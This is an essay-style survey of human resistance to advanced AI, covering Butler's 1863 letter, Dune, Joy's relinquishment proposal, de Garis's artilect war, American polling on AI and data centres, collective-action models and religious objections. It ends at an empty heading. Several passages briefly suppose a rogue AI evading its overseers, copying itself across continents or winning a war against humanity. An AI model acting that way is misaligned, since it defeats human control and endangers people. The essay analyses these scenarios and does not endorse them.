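# Human resistance to advanced AI: its motives, its forms and its limits

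## The question and where it came from

Human resistance to advanced AI is deliberate action, lawful or not, by people who want to stop, slow or limit artificial intelligence. It includes lawsuits, votes, blocked building sites, strikes, sabotage and violence. Writers have predicted something like it since the 1860s, and a few expected it to end in war. It raises two separate questions, whether people will organise against AI on a large scale and whether they could hold back a system far more capable than they are. People often treat evidence about one as an answer to the other.

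Advanced AI means systems that match or exceed skilled people across most intellectual work, along with the systems likely to follow them. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are the companies that train the most capable models of their time. They train them in data centres, which are buildings full of computers that also run the finished models for customers. A data centre needs land, electricity, chips, labour and permits. Each is a possible chokepoint, meaning an input that AI needs and that opponents can withhold.

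Resistance requires some attempt to slow AI down, so a negative opinion alone doesn't count. Someone who argues against a data centre at a planning meeting is resisting, even if their general view of AI is fairly mild, but someone who tells a pollster that AI is frightening and goes on using it is not. Rebellion is narrower than resistance and means open, collective defiance of an established power, whether a government that uses AI or an AI that rules. Suing OpenAI is resistance but hardly rebellion, since the person suing relies on the established courts.

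### Three opponents

It also matters whom people are resisting. Today that is most likely to be the builders, meaning frontier developers and the states that back them. Builders need permits and customers, and their opponents can use courts and elections against them where those institutions work. Rulers who turn AI on their own people are harder to resist, because they may control the courts and police that a company's opponents would turn to. A third possible target is rogue AI, a system that pursues its own goals against the will of the people responsible for it. Nobody could vote it out or shame it, though it would still need electricity and chips.

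Evidence about one of these does not settle the others. A town that keeps out a data centre shows that a company will give up, or build elsewhere, when local politics turns against it. That is very weak evidence about whether the same townspeople could bring down a government that uses AI to operate its cameras and drones, and even weaker evidence about whether they could switch off a system with copies of itself on three continents. Conversely, even if nobody could beat a superintelligence, people might still stop a company from building one.

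The distinction between rulers and rogue machines is older than current AI. Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician whose bombs killed three people over 17 years, drew it in his manifesto, and Bill Joy (2000) quoted the passage at length in *Why the future doesn't need us* because he found some merit in it. Kaczynski supposed that machines could do everything better than people, and that people would either let the machines decide or some people would keep control of them. In the first case, he expected people to drift into dependence, without any seizure of power, until switching the machines off "would amount to suicide". In the second, a tiny elite would control the large systems and no longer need anyone else's work, so everyone else would become superfluous. The drift in the first case is awkward for any theory of revolt because there is no obvious day on which to start one.

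### A letter and a crusade

The call to fight machines is older than the computer. On 13 June 1863 The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius". The writer was Samuel Butler, an English settler who later became a novelist. He had obtained Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after he arrived. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter on nineteenth-century ideas about machines and evolution, records that he had already published an anonymous dialogue about the book in the same paper.

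Butler treats machines as a new kingdom of life. He argues that, from the lever to the engines of the giant steamship *Great Eastern*, they have developed far faster than any animal or plant, and that usefulness to people drives their development as natural selection drives that of other life. People keep adding to machines' power to regulate themselves, which will one day serve them as intellect has served humans. Humans will then be to machines what dogs and horses are to humans. Butler expects machines to treat people kindly, because they will need people to feed them, repair them and above all reproduce them. He still calls for their destruction, writing that "war to the death should be instantly proclaimed against them", with no exceptions. He takes any objection that this is impossible as proof that human servitude has already begun.

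Butler's letter is at least partly a joke (it has people longing for "a fertile union between two steam engines"), but it makes a serious argument. Machines and people need each other, which keeps both safe. People lose this protection once machines can reproduce without help, and Butler remarks that machines already help to make machines. His last argument, that people's failure to revolt proves they are enslaved, is weaker. Nothing could count against it, and some people may leave the steam engines alone because they like having them.

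Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* (1965) and its sequels are set thousands of years after people fought such a war and won it. Herbert called it the Butlerian Jihad, a name many readers take as an allusion to Samuel Butler. He mentions the war in the novels but never narrates it. *Dune notes*, an annotated collection on gwern.net, gathers these references. The glossary of *Dune* dates this 93-year crusade against computers, thinking machines and conscious robots from 201 to 108 "B.G." It left a commandment in the scripture of the age: "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a human mind."

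*Dune notes* makes a decent case that the revolt against thinking machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune* was not the robot uprising people tend to remember. In Herbert's text, people hand their thinking over to machines in the hope of freedom, but this only allows "other men with machines to enslave them". The revolt's slogan is "Man may not be replaced", which would be odd in a war against machines that were trying to kill people. One character, who carries inherited memories of the period, later wishes for a compliant machine adviser because it could be trusted. The murderous computer comes from the prequels that Herbert's son Brian and Kevin J. Anderson wrote after Herbert's death. The reading is open to challenge, since Herbert does describe machines hunting the last humans in their burrows, but he describes this as a future that his characters must avert. Outside fiction, he thought the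 idea that computer intelligence would win out over people made good drama but "ain't gonna happen".

Popular Science's *‘Dune’ tried to warn us against AI* similarly attributes the revolt to fear of the people who designed and controlled the AI. So the most famous fictional war on thinking machines is mainly a war on the rulers who use them. It ends in a taboo that remains after the reasons for it are gone. Thousands of years later, people still train as human computers to do the work of the banned machines, and manufacturers on the planet Ix keep testing the limits of the ban.

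Herbert's novel has given some people a vocabulary for resisting AI, though it is not evidence of what people will do. McBryde (2026), in *The Butlerian Jihad Has Begun*, cites a Guardian report that the man police arrested after the April 2026 firebomb attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went by "Butlerian Jihadist" online. On the other side of the debate, Pethokoukis (2026), in *Less ‘Dune,’ more ‘Foundation’*, complains that AI "doomers" took their script from Herbert.

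### Giving up the research

Joy did not want a war. He was chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems when Wired magazine published his essay in April 2000, and he was careful to say he was not a Luddite, a name taken from the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. He worried about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics together because they share two properties. Their products can copy themselves, so one mistake can become many. Making them also takes knowledge rather than the rare materials and protected secrets needed for a nuclear bomb, so small groups could do harm that only states could do before.

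Joy considered technical shields against such things but rejected them because they would come too late and building them would be about as dangerous as the threat itself. He proposed what he called relinquishment, which meant holding back the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". His model was the United States' unilateral decision to abandon biological weapons, which the 1972 and 1993 treaties on biological and chemical weapons then built on. He acknowledged that relinquishment would be difficult. The 1946 Baruch Plan for international control of nuclear technology had failed. Weapons technologies were also easier to control because they were mostly military, whereas robotics and genetics have enormous civilian markets. Inspectors would therefore have to look inside private companies on a scale nobody had tried, which would compromise some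 privacy and trade secrets. Joy did not mention that the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty and went on running a large secret biological weapons programme.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts had set off Joy's alarm, replied that October in *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000). He argued that the technologies were inevitable and that ethical guidelines and responsible oversight were the better course. Inevitability is a strong claim, given that states have given up whole classes of weapons, however imperfectly. Joy had assumed that the technologies would not need large facilities, but the most capable AI does. This helps his proposal, because inspectors can visit such facilities. The finished model, however, is a file that can be copied like any other.

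### The artilect war

Hugo de Garis worked out the war in detail. An Australian researcher, he spent his career trying to build "artificial brains" from circuits that he evolved by trial and error. In *What If AI Succeeds?* (de Garis, 1989), he was already asking for a world conference on what should follow if AI research reached its goal. His book *The Artilect War* came out in 2005. "Artilect" is short for "artificial intellect" and means a godlike superintelligence. A draft with the same title (de Garis, 2001) describes the path to war at length, and a paper also called *The Artilect War* (de Garis, 2008) condenses it.

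De Garis begins by comparing the brain's processing speed with that of a hypothetical hand-held device. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with 10⁴ connections each, and he assumes ten bits a second per connection, which makes 10¹⁶ bits a second. A device that stored one bit on every atom and switched it in a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds) would process about 10⁴⁰ bits a second, or 10²⁴ (a trillion trillion) times as many. He expected memory at one bit per atom by about 2020, and the industry came nowhere near it. As he grants, switching speed is not intelligence, and neuroscience would have to supply the rest. But the war he predicts does not depend on this ratio; it requires only machines that are clearly superior to people, and people who can see them coming.

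Humanity then divides over artilects. Cosmists want to build them. They think human concerns are trivial compared with the cosmos and treat the work as a religion for scientists. They are also supported by commercial interests and the military rivalry between the United States and China. Terrans want to prevent artilects from being built, because they reason that only then is the risk of extermination zero. They add that machines this complex can come only from repeated mutation and testing, so no one can predict what they will do or credibly estimate the danger. A smaller group, the Cyborgs, hopes to become artilects by adding components to their own brains, and Terrans regard them as Cosmists in disguise. De Garis called himself a Cosmist at heart and kept building, but he also publicly warned of the danger that Terrans fear.

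The 2001 draft goes from there to war roughly as follows:

1. Household robots improve with every model, and their owners begin to wonder how clever they will get.
2. The argument leaves the laboratories. Priests take it up in their pulpits, then politicians do.
3. Fringe groups sabotage companies and assassinate their chiefs. Most people still accept the machines, grudgingly, as long as the machines hurt no one.
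4. A machine does something terrible. It might be a household robot that poisons its owners or a weapons network that slips out of control. The public turns, and the United Nations tries to ban intelligence above a safe level.
5. Countries that live off the industry hold out and perhaps face an embargo, but in time every government adopts the Terran position. Committed Cosmists go underground.
6. The Cosmists build in secret, possibly in an asteroid colony of a few hundred people with its own advanced weapons. The Terrans find out.

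The 2008 paper has a blunter ending. Terrans seize a world government in a coup and begin to exterminate Cosmists and Cyborgs, who have anticipated the attack and fight back.

The Terrans strike first because of timing. De Garis distinguishes two wars: the artilect war, which humans fight against each other over whether to build the machines, and a "species dominance war" between humans and machines. He gives the Terrans some chance in the first and "zero chance" in the second, where the machines would have what strategists call a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overcome all opponents together. Every year of waiting brings the second war closer, so people who believe this have a motive to attack while the enemy is still human. De Garis has the Terrans make a crude moral calculation, weighing a few million dead Cosmists against the whole species. With eight billion people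 alive, killing ten million is the smaller expected loss once the chance of extinction passes one in 800, and a Terran who thinks the chance is unknowable cannot rule out that it is higher than that.

His own forecast undermines this calculation, though. If the Cosmists are armed and ready, a first strike would lead to far more than ten million deaths. By the same reasoning, a war that killed four billion people would be justified only if extinction were otherwise more likely than not (leaving aside people not yet born). Terrans who can foresee the counterattack have good reason to prefer treaties and inspections. In the 2001 sequence, they have already won politically before the shooting starts, so the "strike" looks more like governments enforcing a ban with nuclear weapons than an uprising.

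De Garis gets his figure of billions of deaths from a graph of war deaths. He plots one million for the Napoleonic wars, 20 million for the First World War and 50 to 100 million for the Second, then extends the line to the late twenty-first century. He chose these three points, and adding the Taiping Rebellion, which killed some 20 million people or more in China in the 1850s and 1860s, would break the steady rise. The graph supports the claim that a major war with future weapons could be worse than any before it, but it gives no reason to expect the war he predicts.

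### What can be checked

Some of de Garis's premises can now be tested. He believed there were two clear camps of similar size because his lecture audiences split almost evenly when he asked whether to build artilects despite the risk. He had expected only about one in ten to be Cosmists. But people who attend a talk on godlike machines are an unusual sample, and he guessed that most of the public would become Terrans once they were frightened enough. Surveys can measure public opinion better than these votes, and can also show whether opponents form a single camp or object for different reasons, such as fear of extinction, fear of losing a job or noise from a data centre.

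De Garis and Herbert also differ on religion. De Garis gave most of the religious faith to the builders and mentioned the clergy in one line of his story, while Herbert gave it to the supporters of the ban. The responses of churches and believers to AI so far bear on both accounts.

The path to war also implies an order of events: fringe violence, then a disaster, then a ban, and finally a first strike by organised, armed opponents. A lone attacker with a petrol bomb fits the first stage but is very far from the last. If bans or pauses came without a disaster, or a disaster came and no ban followed, the middle of the sequence would be wrong.

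De Garis's premise about speed is the one that events could most easily disprove. He called the years between the first signs of machine intelligence and its explosive growth the "climbing time", and guessed that it would last ten years or more and start no earlier than 2030. Machines that could hold a fluent conversation were on sale well before then. If the climb takes less than about five years, he wrote, the public dispute will not have time to intensify and humans will not fight each other over artilects. The only possible war would then be between humans and the machines.

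## From dislike of AI to action against it

Hugo de Garis's lecture audiences split about evenly over whether to build godlike machines. In national surveys, by contrast, most people are uneasy about AI but not fiercely opposed to it, a few are keen, and a large share are both worried and excited.

The share of Americans who view AI negatively depends on the question. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five American surveys that recruited people at random rather than letting anyone sign up. In all five, more people were negative than positive, but many chose a middle answer when they had one. In June 2026 the Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel, and 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. In October the polling firm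 Ipsos asked 2,545 adults whether AI was good or bad for society, with no middle answer, and 57% chose bad and 42% good (*Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, ABC News, 2026). Only 17% chose "extremely bad", which is a better guide to the number of committed opponents than the 57%, but is still about 45 million people.

Pew has asked its question every year since 2021, and McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, give the whole series. Concern jumped from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, just after ChatGPT came out, and has barely moved since. The backlash of 2026 does not show up in that total. It does show up among the young. These are the percentages in each age group who were more concerned than excited:

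| Age | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
| 30–49 | 34 | 48 | 47 | 48 | 51 |
| 50–64 | 41 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |
| 65 and over | 43 | 61 | 59 | 56 | 59 |

Concern about AI rose 16 points among adults under 30 in two years, while it has fallen among people aged 50 to 64 since 2023. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) shows a similar pattern in a survey of 3,270 adults in May. The share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% to 39% in a year, returning to its 2023 level. Among under-30s, however, it rose from 27% to 47% in two years. This matters for resistance because protest movements recruit heavily among the young.

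Majorities also want AI to slow down. In a late September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% said that AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Fewer want it to stop. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), also from September, people had four options, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. Yet in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns for a pause, just under two-thirds backed an immediate pause until developers prove AI safe. The difference is probably due largely to whether people could choose a milder option.

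American parties are moving apart on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals with this worry has risen from 42% to 61% since 2023, while the share of conservatives has stayed at about 45%. YouGov polls volunteers, so its trends are more reliable than its levels. Countries differ even more. In Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries, the share of people more concerned than excited about AI ran from 16% in South Korea to about 50% in the United States and Italy. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) describes a 37-country survey from the next year, which again found a mix of concern and excitement, with pessimism about jobs and inequality. American polls are therefore a poor guide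 to world opinion, but they matter more than most because so many frontier developers are American.

### The data centre next door

People object more strongly to a data centre near their home than to AI in general, but here too the results depend heavily on the question's wording. In Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, a March 2026 survey, 71% of adults opposed a data centre in their area, including 48% who strongly opposed it. Only 53% opposed a local nuclear power plant. At about the same time, the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania found only 49% opposed to a data centre, probably because its survey let people say that they neither supported nor opposed one. In a Politico poll that appears in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*, supporters outnumbered opponents by 37% to 28%, but support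 fell to 23% if the data centre would add $5 a month to people's energy bills.

A change within one survey is stronger evidence than any of these levels. *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) reports that opposition grew from 49% to 61% over four months, with the later figure coming from a survey of 1,320 adults in June and July. The share who expected AI to be bad for the country was essentially unchanged over the same period, going from 42% to 39%. Majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents opposed local data centers, as did 70% of people under 30, the highest share of any age group.

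When Gallup asked these opponents for their reasons, half mentioned the use of resources such as water and energy, and about a fifth each mentioned local quality of life and economic costs. Most of them are not objecting to AI itself. Someone who fears extinction and someone who fears a higher water bill can oppose the same permit, but if the developer offers to pay for the water, only the first may still object.

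### Opposing what one uses

More than a billion people use AI, and many of them are also in the majorities above. In a Pew survey of 5,119 American adults in February 2026, 49% used chatbots, up from 33% on a slightly different question in 2024, and 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026).

People who dislike AI can still have reasons to use it. In the Ipsos poll, 50% said AI was good for them personally and 42% said it was good for society. A student who gives up chatbots loses their help without changing the job market, while classmates keep using them. Some use is also hard to avoid, since 60% of Americans read the AI summaries that search engines put above their results.

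People who use AI tend to have a milder opinion of it. In the Annenberg survey, 29% of heavy users expected AI to be bad for the country, compared with 54% of people who had not used it in the past month. The survey doesn't show whether using AI improves people's opinion of it or people who like AI use it more. Opposition to a local data centre was similar in both groups, at 60% of heavy users and 64% of non-users. So a company cannot assume that its customers are supporters. Campaigners also cannot assume that the half of Americans who don't use chatbots are boycotting them, because many may simply have no use for one.

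### Why most people stay at home

None of the poll questions above was about whether people would march, boycott a company or change their vote. Answers to such questions would greatly overstate how many people would act, since people over-report even having voted.

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why large groups with a common interest often do nothing about it. Suppose that opponents won a moratorium, a legal pause, on training more powerful AI. Everyone would get whatever safety it brought, including the people who had done nothing. Each person is therefore better off leaving the work to others, which is the free-rider problem. A purely self-interested person acts only if

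p × B > c

where B is what success is worth to them, p is how much their own effort raises the chance of success, and c is what the effort costs them.

A made-up example shows how strong this is. Suppose a woman believes that a moratorium would cut her own risk of dying because of AI by ten percentage points. If she values her life at $10 million, which is near the figure American regulators use, then B is $1 million. If one more marcher raises the chance of a moratorium by one in ten million, marching is worth ten cents to her, less than the bus fare. Now suppose that she would pay $2,000 to avoid a data centre next door, and that attending the planning meeting raises the chance of a refusal by one in fifty. Attending is worth $40 to her. She therefore has more reason to go to the meeting than to march, even though she fears extinction far more than the data centre.

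Taken literally, the theory implies that hardly anyone would march or vote, but millions do. People also act from duty or anger, to be with others, and because they care about other people. If the woman counts the same benefit for all 340 million Americans, the benefit she considers rises from ten cents to $34 million. Olson's argument is more useful for predicting who will organise first. Small groups with a lot at stake per person have an advantage, as do groups with an existing organisation that can reward members for taking part. Neighbours and trade unions are therefore likely to organise before the general public.

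It is easy to tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast, but the same person may care more about rents or petrol prices and vote on those instead. Those who do want to vote on AI have no obvious party to vote for. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Action also takes time and money, and people sometimes lose their jobs over it. They can lose their freedom if they act against a ruler who uses AI to police the streets.

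Many people also doubt that anything will work. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, a majority expected superhuman AI to arrive anyway, and the figures imply that this included some of those who wanted a pause. Pew found that 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. In Olson's terms, their p is close to zero. This belief is partly self-fulfilling, because it deters people who might have changed the odds by acting together.

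### Thresholds

Olson's calculation treats each person as deciding alone, but people watch each other. The sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled this in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). A person's threshold is the number of others who must already be acting before they join in, so someone with a threshold of 0 will start alone.

If 100 people in a square have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 acts first. That is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and the process continues until all 100 have joined.

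If the person with threshold 1 had threshold 2 instead, and the other 99 people stayed the same, the protest would end with a single protester. The person with threshold 0 would still start, but two people would now need to see two others acting before they joined, and everyone else would need to see more. The average threshold would rise only from 49.5 to 49.51.

The example depends on a neat row of thresholds, but participation can jump in the same way in less orderly crowds. Suppose thresholds in a large crowd follow a bell curve centred on 25% of the crowd. If the standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) is 12 percentage points, the protest stalls with about 4% taking part, but if it is 12.5, almost everyone ends up taking part. Participation stops growing at the first level where the share of people willing to act equals the share already acting, and the slightly wider spread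 removes the stopping point near 4%.

Opinion polls are therefore a poor way to forecast revolt, because no survey could detect the difference between those two crowds, let alone between the two squares. A majority that dislikes AI may never produce a movement, and a lack of protest doesn't prove that people are content. The problem is worse under repressive governments, where people hide what they think. The economist Timur Kuran argued in *Now Out of Never* (1991) that this concealment is why the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe surprised nearly everyone, including many of the people who took part. The threshold model also suggests that a ruler would want AI surveillance to find the person with threshold 0, because the police would then have much less to fear from the other 99.

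In real crowds, unlike in the model, people don't see everyone else, they drop out, and they join more readily when friends are going. The most important difference is that real crowds have organisers. A union branch that brings thirty members to the square together carries the crowd past the missing threshold of 1. The existence of such groups is probably a better predictor of action than the level of dislike, and forecasters can observe it. Their forecasts should still give substantial probability to both no action and large-scale action.

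### Events that could move many people at once

A shock could lower thousands of people's thresholds for action on the same day, and mass layoffs are the usual example. In June, 71% of Americans told Pew that AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. But losing work does not reliably make people rebel. In *Marienthal* (1933), Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel described far more resignation than anger in an Austrian village where the textile mill had closed around 1930 and put most people out of work. The villagers took less part in politics and borrowed fewer library books, although they had more time to read. AI layoffs may also come one company at a time, with managers and economists disputing the cause. Workers who still have jobs and fear losing them may be more likely to organise than workers who have already lost them.

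De Garis expected an AI disaster to turn the public against AI, and nuclear power offers a partial precedent. On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Nobody died, yet on 6 May at least 65,000 people marched against nuclear power in Washington. An existing movement mobilised them, and nobody doubted that the reactor was to blame. Blame might be less clear after an AI disaster. If an AI system helped someone to shut down a hospital network, many people would blame the attacker. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52% were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own.

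Insiders' warnings have already had something like a test. In September 2026, the month in which the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over the risk of extinction, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. The polls that followed contained some alarming numbers. Quinnipiac found 73% at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. But one poll after an event can't show that the event changed anything, and the comparisons that do exist are mixed:

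- Quinnipiac had asked in March whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, and 55% said more harm. In September it was 53%.
- The 64% in the AP-NORC poll who thought AI was developing too quickly is almost the same as Pew's 63% from February, though the two pollsters offered different answers.
- YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), on a poll from 18 to 21 September, does report a rise. In that poll, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

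The warnings probably made some people take the worst risks more seriously without changing their general view of AI. The effect may have been weaker on the right, where President Trump was calling such warnings a "hoax". Opinion also had little room to move, since most Americans already wanted AI to slow down before anyone resigned. They lacked a reason to think that their own effort would make a difference, and a warning about extinction doesn't provide one. None of these polls measured participation. To show that the warnings increased it, someone would have to count marchers, new members or donations before and after September.

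The rise in opposition to data centres is the clearest recent shift, and it came before the warnings. By the time the Annenberg results came out, people were protesting in dozens of states, and New York and Texas had paused permits for large data centres. Opinion may have driven the protests, or people may have made up their minds about data centres after seeing their neighbours object.

### Is it a moral panic?

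Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) argue in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* that much of the backlash resembles a moral panic. The sociologist Stanley Cohen used the term for episodes in which the press exaggerates a minor incident, public figures denounce the culprits as a threat to society, experts offer remedies, and the authorities bring in controls that outlast the panic. The outrage far exceeds the harm, and blaming the culprits, whom Cohen called "folk devils", distracts people from deeper problems.

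Luccioni and LaCroix see two differences with AI. The folk devil is an imaginary all-powerful machine instead of a group of people. The loudest warnings also come from the heads of the companies that build the systems, who benefit because a product that could destroy civilisation must be powerful and therefore valuable. On this view, a protester who carries a picture of a killer robot helps advertise the companies' products, and the fear draws attention away from existing harms and the people responsible for them.

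One could reply that many of those harms are well documented, so the anger about them is proportionate. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 for a theft he had not committed, after face recognition software wrongly matched him to a photo. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of benefit fraud, with the help of a risk-scoring algorithm, and the government resigned over the affair in 2021. Luccioni and LaCroix call the underlying anxieties "genuine and justified" and write that data centres have severely strained local power and water supplies, but they object to where the fear is directed.

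The polls only partly support their account. In the Annenberg survey, Americans expected AI to help medical research but to harm privacy and children's safety online, whereas people who feared a single imaginary machine would be expected to dislike AI across the board. More Americans fear people who misuse AI than AI acting alone. The events of September also moved opinion less than they should have if company alarm were driving the backlash. The companies' warnings may have impressed investors, but they have worked badly as advertising to the public, since 74% told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. A motive to exaggerate doesn't make a warning false, and researchers with nothing to sell have given similar warnings.

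Luccioni and LaCroix are more convincing when they complain that "AI" is too vague a target. The placards they describe show armed robots, surveillance cameras and figures for the water that chatbots use. Protesters would need different laws to address each of these concerns, and would face different opponents. For example, a government could fully meet the demand about water and still keep buying surveillance cameras.

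## Religious and other worldview objections

Some people would object to advanced AI even if it were safe, used little electricity and took no one's job, because they think it is wrong to build it, or to treat it as a person, a teacher or an heir. They should be unusually hard to buy off, since a company can pay for a town's water but cannot improve its product enough to satisfy someone who thinks the product should not exist. Whether they will resist is less clear, because most religious leaders who criticise AI want people to govern it, and few want people to give it up.

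### Taking the place of God

The argument that AI usurps what belongs to God often starts from the Tower of Babel. In Genesis, people build a tower towards heaven to make a name for themselves, and God confuses their language and scatters them. Applied to AI, the argument is roughly:

1. Only God may create minds, and only God deserves people's ultimate trust.
2. Developers are trying to create a mind, and users are starting to give it that trust.
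3. People who take God's role are guilty of pride, and people who give it to an object are guilty of idolatry.
4. So developers should abandon the attempt, and users should keep their trust for God.

The second premise contains two accusations. A few builders have come close to admitting the first. De Garis, for one, saw the work as a religion, though most engineers would say they are making a product. The evidence for the second is better. According to Barna, a Christian polling firm, nearly half of practising Christians in the United States would trust AI with their spiritual growth, although faith is one of the subjects they ask it about least. *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), from the Vatican's offices for doctrine and culture, warned that AI could be a more seductive idol than those in the Bible, which had mouths but could not speak, and that people who worshipped it would really be worshipping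 themselves.

Believers disagree about the first premise. In a Talmudic story, a rabbi named Rava creates a man and sends him to Rabbi Zeira, who speaks to him, gets no answer and returns him to dust. Nobody in the story criticises Rava for making him. Fear of idols is much weaker outside Judaism, Christianity and Islam. Many Hindus honour their tools at the festival of Ayudha Puja, and some put garlands on their computers. In 2019 Kodaiji, a Buddhist temple in Kyoto, introduced a robot in the form of Kannon, a figure of compassion, to give sermons.

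### A dignity that no machine can have

The argument from dignity rests on the Jewish and Christian belief that God made every human being in his image, so a person's worth doesn't depend on intelligence or usefulness. On this view, machines are not made in God's image, so they cannot have that worth, however able they become. It is therefore wrong to treat a machine as a person, or to treat people as if they were just slower machines. The Southern Baptist Convention is the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, and its public policy arm, the ERLC, bases its guidance on this idea in *The Work of Our Hands* (2025).

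The religious argument that human worth doesn't depend on intelligence becomes more useful as AI improves. If intelligence gave people their worth, a superintelligence would be worth more than any person, and people would lose worth when machines overtook their skills. Secular defenders of human rights need some version of the same claim, but they can't use the religious reason for it.

In December 2026, faith leaders opposed moves by Delaware and Argentina to recognise companies that AI agents operate. An interfaith group called the Faith Family Technology Network responded to the moves with an open letter, "Against Personhood for AI". Christian (2026), in *Several US bishops protest legal ‘personhood’ for AI*, lists the letter's three "truths": an AI system does not become a person by imitating human traits, it is "made, not born", and it has no rights. The signers say many of their traditions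 trace personhood to "an immortal soul or a divinely-inspired breath of life". Catholic World Report's *Archbishops, Catholic leaders sign letter rejecting ‘AI personhood’* (2026) reports nearly 150 signers, while WORLD's *Religious leaders join pushback against AI personhood* (2026) reports more than 200. They included some OpenAI employees and 15 Catholic bishops, by the count in Catholic Culture's *15 US bishops sign statement against personhood for AI* (2026).

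The argument from the soul is weaker in law than in theology. Corporations have no souls, yet courts have treated them as legal persons for centuries because it is convenient for them to own property and be sued. Katherine Forrest, a former federal judge, points out in an essay for the Yale Law Journal's online forum that legal personhood has always been flexible and that judges and legislators have granted it by degrees. The objection that AI is "made, not born" doesn't settle much either, since in Genesis God made Adam. The signers would have a stronger case if they relied on responsibility, because a court can fine or imprison the directors of an ordinary corporation, but a company run by an AI may have nobody behind it to punish.

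According to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, twelve American states have considered bills since 2022 that rule out legal personhood for AI, declare it not conscious, or do something similar. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have passed theirs. The essay's complaint about the consciousness clauses is fair, because a legislature can set legal rights, such as who may own land, but it can't determine whether something feels pain. These laws are among the clearest legal successes for a worldview objection so far, although it is hard to know how much religion influenced them. They place little burden on frontier developers, who don't need their models to be legal persons to sell them.

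### The last days

In the Book of Revelation, a beast rules the world, its image comes to life and speaks, and nobody can buy or sell without its mark. Some Christians see AI in this description. *AI Has a God Problem* (Higgins, 2026) describes a sermon on Revelation in which Joseph Hutchinson, the pastor of a Baptist church of about 150 people in South Carolina, told his congregation that "AI wants to be God". Hutchinson has preached for some 50 years and hears more anxiety about AI than he has heard about wars or the economy.

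Some Christians argue that AI belongs to the final tyranny described in Revelation and that believers should therefore have no part in it. This assumes that Revelation describes real future events and that AI fits the description. The second assumption is the weak one. Christians have previously identified barcodes, credit cards and vaccines as the mark of the beast, so the description is loose enough to match most new technology that people dislike.

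It is also unclear how believers should respond. If God has already fixed how the world ends, they can refuse the mark of the beast but have little reason to lobby politicians to prevent its arrival. AI developers can even use the prophecy in their own defense. In lectures in San Francisco in 2025, Peter Thiel, an investor who co-founded the data analysis company Palantir, suggested that the Antichrist would gain power by promising to protect people from AI and similar dangers. On that reading, believers should fear the people who want to stop AI.

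### Loyalty to one's own kind

One objection does not depend on belief in God. In "The Human Prejudice" (2006), the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined aliens who are wise, fair and well informed, and who conclude that this part of the universe would be better without humans. He thought that a human who weighed their case and joined them would have misunderstood something, and that the proper response was to ask "Which side are you on?"

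On this view, people are entitled to favour members of their own group, as parents favour their own children, and humanity is such a group. An AI is not a member, so people may refuse to give way to it even if it is cleverer and kinder than they are. The philosopher Peter Singer would call this speciesism and compare it to racism, since racists also appeal to belonging. But loyalty has limits that racists ignore. Parents may spend their money on their own children but may not hurt other people's. By analogy, loyalty to humans would justify keeping control of the world but would not excuse cruelty to a machine that could suffer.

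This objection applies best to a rogue AI. It applies to companies only to the extent that they are building humanity's replacement. It is no reason to oppose a dictator who uses AI cameras, because he is human. The argument from dignity applies to all three cases.

### "Disarming" AI

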